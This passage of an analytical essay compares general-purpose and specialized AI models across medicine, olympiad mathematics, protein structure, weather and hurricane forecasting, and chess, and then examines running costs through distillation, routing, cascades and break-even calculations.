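Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, reached a similar result in June 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute over it. Three general models outperformed OpenEvidence and another medical product, UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 questions from two standard tests. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the answers to such questions, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians graded the answers blind, and the general models again did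 better. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest, alleging that team members had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers, in their own specialties, to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as many as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more than it won. OpenEvidence's margin was 23 points among physicians who had no account with it, but only 14 points on questions from an independent test.

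OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2 percent of those it contacted completed the evaluation. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician who analyzed the results did not know which system was which. A bigger problem is that the questions came from physicians who had already chosen to ask them on OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If other physicians do the same, both findings could be right, because the German test consisted of treatment plans, while many of the American questions were short factual queries, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass. This is only a partial explanation, since about half of the questions Feng and colleagues drew included details about a patient.

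Smaller tests also favor specialists or show similar results for both. Experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model customized for digestive diseases, 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. *Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and the general assistant Microsoft Copilot ranked highest, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind.

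A medical product that beats general models may not owe its advantage to separate training. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one such product, Doctorina, which has separate agents for questioning the patient, translating, reading attachments and writing the final recommendation. Each agent runs on one of four general models from OpenAI. In Barnett's terms, Doctorina's makers paid A and OpenAI paid G. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature, but none of these studies separates the effect of that training from that of retrieving good documents. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization" and do not conclude that general models are unsuitable for the job.

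### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth 42 points in total. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind switched from systems built for mathematics to a general-purpose model between the 2024 and 2025 contests. In 2024, experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, then worked for two to three days, solved four problems and scored 28 points. In 2025, a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

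This Gemini differed somewhat from the general product because Google had given it extra training on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some hints about olympiad problems. An OpenAI model also scored 35 points that year. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's statement that the model was not specific to the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. Both results were atypical of that year's models. *MathArena* (2025), which tests language models on newly released contest problems, found that the models it tried scored below 40 percent on the 2025 olympiad, whereas 35 points is 83 percent.

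By 2026, ordinary general models could reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, gave eight models that year's problems and had the proofs graded blind. It reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, and that the most capable models had already achieved perfect scores.

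A specialized system from Huawei also scored 42. Zhong (2026), in *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI takes IMO 2026 gold with a full 42 points*, a report in Chinese, describes it as an agent optimized for competitions and not a general model. It translated problems into formal terms and used outside tools for algebra and geometry. A third perfect score is harder to classify. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that it came from the smallest of three related models by the social media company Xiaohongshu, but gives no details of the model's training. The 2026 results show that a developer no longer needs a system built for mathematics to win gold, but they cannot show which approach is better because 42 is the maximum score.

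General models have also advanced on harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the hardest tier in mid-2026, compared with less than 10 percent for an Anthropic model at the start of the year. Anthropic does not develop its Claude models specifically for mathematics. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists improvements in coding, computer use and long office tasks as well as mathematical reasoning.

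### Did the specialists have too little computing power?

General models may win only where the specialized ones were trained with too little computing power, and some of the evidence supports this. BloombergGPT scored higher than BLOOM on all five tasks in the table, with less than a third as many parameters. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters each beat the general LLaMA-2 model of the same size on every test of clinical reasoning, but GPT-4 beat them all. So narrow training helped at equal size, and GPT-4 won through greater scale or better training.

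Some specialists with little computing power beat general-purpose models, which weakens the objection. The small finance models beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. On the medical task of finding disease names in text, GPT-4 scored 71 and the best specialized system scored 90. These tasks have narrow, fixed outputs, and the specialists had many labeled examples to learn from.

A fair test would give a specialist as much computing power as the general model. The olympiad systems of 2024 come closest, since Google DeepMind could afford plenty of computing power and let them run for days. A general model overtook them within a year, but it benefited from that year's progress and from extra training in mathematics, so even this comparison is imperfect. No test described here gave a specialist and a general model equal training budgets at the frontier, so the objection may be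 correct as a claim about technology.

It is weaker as a forecast, because specialist models lack computing power for an economic reason. They have too few customers to pay for it. A medical model that cost as much to train as Gemini Ultra would have to earn back $130 million from medical customers alone. If spending kept tripling each year, keeping up with the frontier would cost about 30 times as much three years later. Smith's Highland nailer also had too few buyers to support his specialty.

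A medical developer with a frontier budget would also run short of training data. Korinek and Vipra expected high-quality public text to run out soon even for general models, and only part of that text is medical. The developer would have to fill much of the training run with other material, as Bloomberg did on a smaller scale, and would end up with a general-purpose model that knew a lot of medicine. This reasoning applies to work that people do in words, but applies less to fields such as protein structure and weather, which have large datasets of their own.

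## Where do specialized models still beat general ones?

The AI models that predict protein shapes and hurricane paths cannot read or write a sentence. Their developers trained them from scratch on scientific data, and general-purpose models have not replaced them.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes the chain's amino acids as a string of letters and predicts where the atoms are, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about a ten-millionth of a millimeter, less than the width of a carbon atom.

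AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. The network uses these clues to fill in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It revises the entries in groups of three, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A final stage turns the table into coordinates. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its final stage starts with randomly scattered atoms and moves them into place step by step.

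A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across trillions of words. The 2020 AlphaFold learned mainly from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive, and it has fewer than 100 million weights. Both use attention, a general technique for learning which parts of an input are relevant to which others. But AlphaFold's rule about groups of three amino acids builds in a fact of geometry that would not help a model read a contract.

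AlphaFold's successors still deal only with molecules, but they predict more about them. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced IsoDDE. According to Clinlabint, it predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together, models how antibodies attach to their targets, estimates binding strength, and finds pockets on a protein where a drug could bind. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports that on the first of these tasks IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy for structures very different from those in its training data. This matters for drug design because, as Isomorphic Labs points out, much of biology and chemistry is still unexplored.

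IsoDDE is broader than AlphaFold partly because it contains more models. The AAP press release *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding* describes it as several proprietary models that form one engine. That is close to the broad service made of narrower ones that Drexler expected in 2019, though a single company owns all the models.

### How a learned weather model works

Traditional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. A learned forecaster replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that Google DeepMind now uses. The model represents the globe as a grid of about a million points, a quarter of a degree apart. At each point it tracks six quantities, such as temperature and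 humidity, at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and six more at the surface. This gives 84 values per point, or about 87 million for the whole atmosphere.

The network takes two of these snapshots, the present one and one from six hours earlier, and produces a snapshot for six hours ahead. It then treats its own output as the present and repeats the step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. If Xᵗ is the state of the atmosphere at step t, the probability of a whole sequence of weather is the product of the probabilities of the single steps:

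p(X¹, …, X⁶⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = ∏ p(Xᵗ | Xᵗ⁻¹, Xᵗ⁻²), for t = 1 to 60

Nobody can measure the atmosphere completely, so a single forecast isn't enough. At each step the model draws 32 random numbers that slightly alter the network's calculations everywhere on the globe at once. Different draws therefore produce different forecasts, each a coherent weather pattern. Alet and colleagues also trained four versions of the network separately and had each produce a share of the forecasts.

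During training, the model makes two forecasts at a time. Its score is their average error minus half the distance between them, and lower is better. Suppose it forecasts 22 and 24 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20. The average error is 3 and half the distance is 1, so the score is 2. Two forecasts of 24 would score 4. Subtracting half the distance rewards the model for varying its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, but varying them too widely makes the score worse on average, because both forecasts will often be far from the actual temperature and on the same side of it.

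Most of the training data are reconstructions of past weather, in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between measurements, so the learned models depend heavily on the older method they now outperform. They are also cheap to train. Each of the four networks took 490 chip-days, or about 47,000 chip-hours in total. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $235,000, compared with an estimated $130 million of computing power for Gemini Ultra. The smaller figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, but it helps explain why a weather model needs so few customers to pay for itself.

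### Hurricanes

Forecasters judge a hurricane forecast mainly by how well it predicts the storm's track (the path of its center) and intensity (its strongest sustained wind). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of a paper published in *Nature* that August, describes the company's cyclone model. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day errors averaged around 100 km for track and 11 knots (20 km/h) for intensity.

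Official hurricane forecasts are harder to beat than any single earlier model because specialists at the US National Hurricane Center compare and blend many models. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts its average Atlantic track error in 2025 at 37 km for 12-hour forecasts, 99 km for 48 hours and 300 km for 120 hours. The report also compares these forecasts with DeepMind's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results for 2026 up to September 6.

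| Season and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Official better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours | Official among the best at every lead time |
| 2026, Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific | DeepMind better, by up to 30 percent at 120 hours | About equal |

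AI models did strikingly well at forecasting Hurricane Isaias, which hit Destin, Florida, in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The main European and American physics-based systems predicted landfall a day or more too late. AI models from the same two forecasting centers predicted the track much better than their physics-based counterparts, though not as well as DeepMind's.

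The official forecasts in these comparisons include some of the skill of DeepMind's model, because the center's forecasters can look at its output before they issue their own forecast. The center also deliberately gives up some accuracy by adjusting its track gradually, since emergency managers cannot easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall but jumped around far more than the official forecast. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

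Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of DeepMind's *Nature* paper. So are Wallace Hogsett, whose company analyzed the Isaias forecasts, and John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who helped write the center's report. This overlap matters less than it would if the results depended on judgment, because track error is the distance between two points on a map, and anyone with the forecasts can measure it again.

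### Broader models within a science

Hurricane forecasting used to require two kinds of model. Coarse global models did best on track, which depends on huge air currents, and detailed regional models did best on intensity, which depends on what happens near the storm's core. DeepMind's model does both with a grid about 100 times coarser than the traditional detailed models use, and its developers don't fully understand why this works. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, says that Google has no hurricane-specific model and pushes its everyday weather model to its limits. That slightly overstates the case, because the model had extra training on storm records. Still, a model of the world's weather has mostly overtaken models of one kind of storm, which resembles GPT-4's victory over BloombergGPT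 on a smaller scale.

In the eastern Pacific in 2025, regional hurricane models predicted intensity better than DeepMind's model at the longer lead times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had to add a specialized correction to its global AI model. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI weather models tend to underestimate how strong storms are. Local 10 reports that in tests on 2025 storms, the correction reduced the European model's intensity error by a factor of three.

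Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes DeepMind's next model, an even broader single network that forecasts global weather, cyclone tracks and conditions at individual weather stations. It updates every hour from live satellite images and predicts sunlight and wind at turbine height for companies that run solar and wind farms. Training it partly on station measurements makes it less dependent on physics-based reconstructions.

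General-purpose models have already overtaken one family of specialized scientific systems, Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad systems, but no comparable result has appeared for protein structures or hurricane tracks. For example, Lowry's comparison for Isaias includes only weather models: DeepMind's, the European and American AI models, and the physics-based ones.

One reason specialized models still beat general ones at weather forecasting is the size of the output. A 15-day global forecast has 60 time steps of 87 million numbers each. If a language model wrote it as text, using one token (a word or fragment of text) per number, it would need about 5.2 billion tokens. At a thousand tokens a second, that would take 60 days, while DeepMind's network takes less than a minute on one chip.

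A general-purpose model can use a specialized model's output instead of doing the task itself. Google's Gemini app, for example, now gets its weather information from WeatherNext 3, a model that only forecasts weather. Software standards for connecting models to outside tools make such arrangements easier and reduce the incentive to build weather forecasting into the general model.

### Chess

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions per second and judges them with a small neural network. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever.

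Language models played far below that level in August 2025, when the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for them. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, which is typical of a casual player. His own rating peaked at 2,882, and the best engines are rated above 3,500, although on a separate scale. The estimate for o3 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which reason far better. But engines examine vastly more positions, and better reasoning has to make up for that difference. A general-purpose model that needs a strong move can also run an engine, so there is little commercial reason to teach it to win without one.

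### What the cases have in common

| Condition | Proteins | Weather | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data other than ordinary text | Amino-acid sequences and atom positions | Physical quantities on a global grid | Board positions |
| Fixed output format | Coordinates | The same 84 values at every point | A legal move |
| Precise objective | Match the measured structure | Low error and an honest spread | Win the game |
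| Plentiful measurements or simulation | About 170,000 structures for the 2020 model | Nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data | As many practice games as the developer wants |
| Low cost per prediction | Often minutes on one chip | Less than a minute on one chip | A fraction of a second on a phone |

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Olympiad mathematics also has a precise objective and a fixed format for proofs, but specialized systems lost their lead there anyway. The obvious difference from weather forecasting is that people also write mathematics in words, so a general-purpose model has already trained on a lot of relevant text. Novels and web pages would probably teach a model little about tomorrow's wind that it couldn't learn from 20 terabytes of atmospheric data.

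A specialized model can beat general ones in a text-based field, as the small finance models of 2023 showed. But it needs large advantages from the other conditions, and it has to keep them as general-purpose models improve.

Even in weather, specialized models may not stay separate from general ones. Developers already build models that handle images and sound along with text, and a developer could add a weather module to a frontier model. Whether this would improve the forecasts depends on how much training on other subjects helps a model predict weather, and no experiment described here has tested that. Drexler's doubts about training one system on radically different subjects seemed reasonable in 2019, and doubts about including weather may not hold up either.

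### Who owns the specialists

AlphaFold, WeatherNext and Stockfish are distinct from any language model in both weights and architecture, and none of them derives from a general-purpose base model. They support the first two steps of the argument for many AI systems, since specialized models do better work in these fields and developers build them.

Ownership of the specialized models is more mixed. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold and WeatherNext as well as the Gemini models, so the first two add to the abilities of a company that already has a frontier model. When WeatherNext supplies forecasts to the Gemini app, Google is making a service for itself that it might otherwise have bought. But the European Centre and the US National Weather Service have their own AI weather models, and DeepMind has released the weights of its 2025 weather models for anyone to use. The Hurricane Center also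 has an agreement with Google to help develop the company's models. Both sides gain because they know different things, much as Smith would have expected, but the exchange is between organizations run by people, not between AI systems.

The systems also have no goals beyond their task. A forecasting network turns two snapshots of the atmosphere into a third and has no preference about where the storm lands. A public agency can therefore use an excellent hurricane model to warn a city in time, but not to restrain a company that owns a frontier model.

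A specialized model can still add to its owner's power. DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and released the model, which let other laboratories build on it. Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE proprietary, and Scientific American reports that scientists working on open-source tools have to guess how to match it. Alphabet is the parent company of both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, so any lead IsoDDE provides in drug design belongs to a group that already has one of the strongest general-purpose models.

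## Do running costs favor smaller, specialized models?

For work that people do in words, the best remaining argument for specialized models is that they may cost less to run. Barnett's comparison of general and separate models left out the cost of each use, which can matter more than the cost of training for a company that handles millions of similar requests. But general models are also getting cheaper, so a specialized model has to earn back its cost before general models become as cheap to run.

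### Why a larger model costs more

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion needs ten times as many. Every parameter is also a number that the computer has to hold in working memory, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The larger one takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several data-center chips. (Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, but they still need memory for all of it.)

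According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Prices differ by a similar factor. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses invented prices within the range providers charged in September 2026. The last column gives the cost of a request with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens.

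| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.015 |
| Mid-sized | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.006 |
| Small | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.0006 |

Price per token can be a misleading guide to running costs, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives an example from Epoch AI. In April 2025 o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, used 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2 could have cost eight times as much per token and still been cheaper to run.

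### Distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose a company pays a frontier model to extract the date, account number and total from invoices. The NVIDIA paper describes how the company could replace it:

1. Record the requests and the large model's answers. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.
2. Remove personal data and bad answers.
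3. Group the requests by similarity to find tasks that recur often.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Train the small model on the recorded examples, adjusting its weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable.
6. Send new requests to the small model, and retrain it as the requests change.

A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which shows which alternatives were nearly as likely. A customer who only buys answers usually has just the text to train on. Either way, the student also learns any of the teacher's mistakes that nobody filtered out.

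What a distilled model can do depends on the examples it learns from. A student trained only on invoices becomes an invoice specialist, while one trained on examples of everything the teacher can do becomes a small general model. AI companies often use distillation in the second way to make cheaper versions of their own models.

A company can also fine-tune a small model without a teacher if it already has correct answers, for example in its accounting records. Fine-tuning takes a few hours of computing on a graphics chip, according to the NVIDIA paper. It can also shorten prompts, since the model no longer needs instructions and examples with every request. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a small business whose customers ask 360,000 questions a month. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, answering them would have cost about $21,000 a month, more than nine tenths of it for reading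 prompts. Shorter prompts now save less money, because providers discount text that a company sends repeatedly. The discount for Anthropic's models is 90 percent, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*.

### Routing and cascades

Routing leaves the models as they are. A router reads each request and picks a model to handle it. If the large model costs ρ times as much per request as the small one, and the router sends a fraction φ of requests to the large one, the total bill falls by a factor of

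R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

With the frontier and small prices in the table, ρ is 25. Sending 5 percent of requests to the frontier model cuts the bill by a factor of about 11 compared with sending all of them there, and sending 10 percent cuts it by a factor of about 7. But the formula assumes that all requests are the same length, and difficult ones are often longer. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which only 2 percent of requests go to the frontier model. R is then about 17, but if each of those requests uses 100 times as many tokens as one sent to the small model, R falls below 1.5.

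The router also has to recognize difficult requests in advance. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on 65,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. The router estimates the probability that the stronger model would give the better answer to a new request. If that probability is above a threshold the operator sets, the router sends the request to the stronger model. The researchers tested this with GPT-4 as the stronger model and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much, as the weaker one.

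On MT Bench, a test of open-ended questions, the best router sent 13 percent of requests to GPT-4 and reached 95 percent of GPT-4's score. Mixtral alone would have reached about 89 percent, so the router closed only half of the gap between the two models. Random routing would have had to send 49 percent of requests to GPT-4 to do the same. On a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects and a test of school mathematics, the best routers had to send about a third of requests to GPT-4 to close half the gap, compared with half for random routing. Without extra training examples closer to the test questions, routers did little or no better than random routing on these two tests.

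A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves on to another model if the answer seems unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested a cascade of three models on judging from news headlines whether the price of gold was rising or falling. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered first, and a small scoring model rated the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade accepted the answer. Otherwise it tried a second cheap model, J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. The cascade cost a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for every headline and was slightly more accurate, because the cheap models got some headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong.

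Cascades tuned to match the accuracy of the best single model cut costs by 98 percent on headlines, 73 percent on a legal task and 59 percent on reading comprehension. The tests were narrow, and the scoring model needed labeled examples of the same kind as the requests.

A two-model cascade sends each request to a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if the cheap model's answer is unacceptable. It adds the cheap model's cost, c₁, to every request and avoids the expensive model's cost, c₂, on the fraction a that the cheap model answers acceptably, so it saves money when a is greater than c₁/c₂. That threshold is 4 percent with the small and frontier prices in the table, and 50 percent if the cheap model costs half as much as the expensive one. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that cascades save less on complex tasks, where small models often fail and each failure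 leads to a full-price call to the large model.

A cascade also needs a good check. Software can easily confirm that an invoice's date is a real date and its total is a number, but Elbakoury and colleagues note that a wrong account number would pass this kind of test. A weak check makes a cascade look cheap because it lets errors through.

### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed, and instructions such as "think hard". Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes. Many users disliked the change. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI quickly brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.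 OpenAI also let users choose between the fast and reasoning modes themselves.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised the share of free users on reasoning models from less than 1 percent to 7 percent in four months, but had hurt daily use because people preferred quick answers. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

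This is weak evidence against routing as a way to save money, because most free users were already using the cheap model and the router increased costs for them. But it shows that users care about speed as well as quality and price, which favors small models.

### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialist pays for itself if

F < N × (g − s − eL)

where F is the fixed cost of tuning it, N is the number of requests the specialist will handle before someone replaces it, and g and s are the costs per request of the general model and the specialist. The last term is the cost of extra errors: e is how much more often the specialist makes a mistake, and L is the average cost of a mistake. If the specialist makes fewer mistakes than the general model, e is negative and the saving grows.

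Suppose tuning the specialist costs $50,000, each request costs $0.005 on the general model and $0.001 on the specialist, and both make mistakes at the same rate. The specialist saves $0.004 per request, so the tuning pays for itself after 12.5 million requests. The small business with 360,000 questions a month would take almost three years to reach that number. If the specialist makes one extra mistake per 1,000 requests, and each mistake costs $2 to fix, the saving halves and the break-even point doubles to 25 million requests. With one extra mistake per 500 requests, the cost of fixing mistakes cancels the saving.

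The specialist's cost per request also depends on how busy it is. If a company rents a chip for $3 an hour and the chip can handle 30,000 requests an hour, each request costs $0.0001 at full use. If only 1,000 requests arrive each hour, each costs $0.003. A provider of a general model can keep its chips busier by combining requests from many customers. The NVIDIA paper acknowledges that it is harder to keep specialists fully used, and that many estimates leave out the cost of setting up the hardware and paying people to maintain it. It describes the question as unsettled, but says better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure should help.

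### Falling prices, rising demand

If the general model's price falls tenfold, from $0.005 to $0.0005 per request, it costs half as much as the specialist, so using the specialist no longer saves money. If the specialist's cost also falls tenfold, perhaps because of better chips, it saves $0.0004 per request and needs 125 million requests to break even.

Even a gradual fall in the general model's price can make the specialist the more expensive option within a year. Suppose the general model's price falls tenfold a year while the specialist's cost stays at $0.001. The general model becomes cheaper after a little more than eight months. A company with a million requests a month would have saved only about $12,500 by then, a quarter of what it spent on tuning. It would need about four million requests a month to break even by that point.

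A tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance is realistic. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks fell at rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent at the time, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

Prices were still falling quickly in 2026. That summer OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. In September it released GPT-6.1 Sol. According to eChai Ventures, OpenAI described the new model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

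The average price companies pay per token falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of quality. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) cites spending data from the company Ramp that show a fourfold fall in a year. One likely reason for the slower fall is that many customers move to better models instead of buying the same quality for less. A specialized model for a fixed task has to compete with the faster-falling price, because its customers need only enough quality for that task.

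Growing demand favors specialized models, as Smith's account of the nailers would suggest. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that the price war is increasing usage. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Some of that 46-fold growth must come from new customers, so a single company's requests for one task may grow much less. But if a company's requests grow tenfold while the amount a specialized model saves per request falls tenfold, the total saving stays the same.

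### Small models in agents

By November 2026 agents were sending 79 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 19 percent a year earlier. The NVIDIA paper had argued in 2025 that small models suit agents' work. An agent calls a model repeatedly for a few kinds of subtask, usually with a fixed output format, so it uses only a small part of what a general model can do. Its logs also provide training examples. The paper recommends using small specialists by default and calling a large model only when necessary. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes much the same recommendation.

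The NVIDIA researchers looked at three open-source agents and estimated how many of their large-model calls specialized small models could handle reliably. The last column below applies the 25-fold price gap from earlier and assumes that all calls are the same length.

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small specialist could handle | Reduction in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | 58% |
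| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | 38% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% | 67% |

The researchers based their estimates on what each agent does and did not build the specialists to test them. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, because it sells graphics cards that can run small models at home, and the paper uses NVIDIA's own small models and software as evidence. But NVIDIA also sells the data-center chips that run large models, and a footnote attributes the paper's views to the researchers, not the company.

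Even if the estimates are right, the remaining calls are the difficult ones, which in MetaGPT include debugging and designing a system's architecture. If these calls are longer than the routine ones, the savings will be smaller than the table suggests.

### Which sizes people use

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter up to November 2025. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones. Low prices alone did not attract many users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small model Qwen 2 7B but was used about 9,000 times as much.

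These figures leave out models that people run on their own computers, and small models are the easiest to run that way. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* argues that many of them do narrow jobs, such as translation on a device, that don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Download counts, by contrast, favor small models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 152 million downloads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 108 million of Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 38 million of gpt-oss-120b, the most popular model in its size class. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and use it to serve a million customers.

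Open-weight models handled 56 percent of the tokens on a gateway run by the company Vercel in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). This shows that many developers will switch models to save money, but it is weak evidence that they are choosing smaller ones, because some open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

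### Small and specialized

Small models and specialized models are easy to confuse because both can be cheap. A small general model offers lower quality at a lower price in every field, while a specialist is better in one field than in others. At the prices in the first table, a dollar pays for about 67 requests to a frontier model or 1,667 to a small one. Suppose both models can handle a workload of easy contracts and easy X-ray reports, but tuning the small model on contracts makes half of its X-ray reports unusable.

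| Model | Contracts per dollar | Usable X-ray reports per dollar | Opportunity cost of one contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general | 67 | 67 | 1 report |
| Small general | 1,667 | 1,667 | 1 report |
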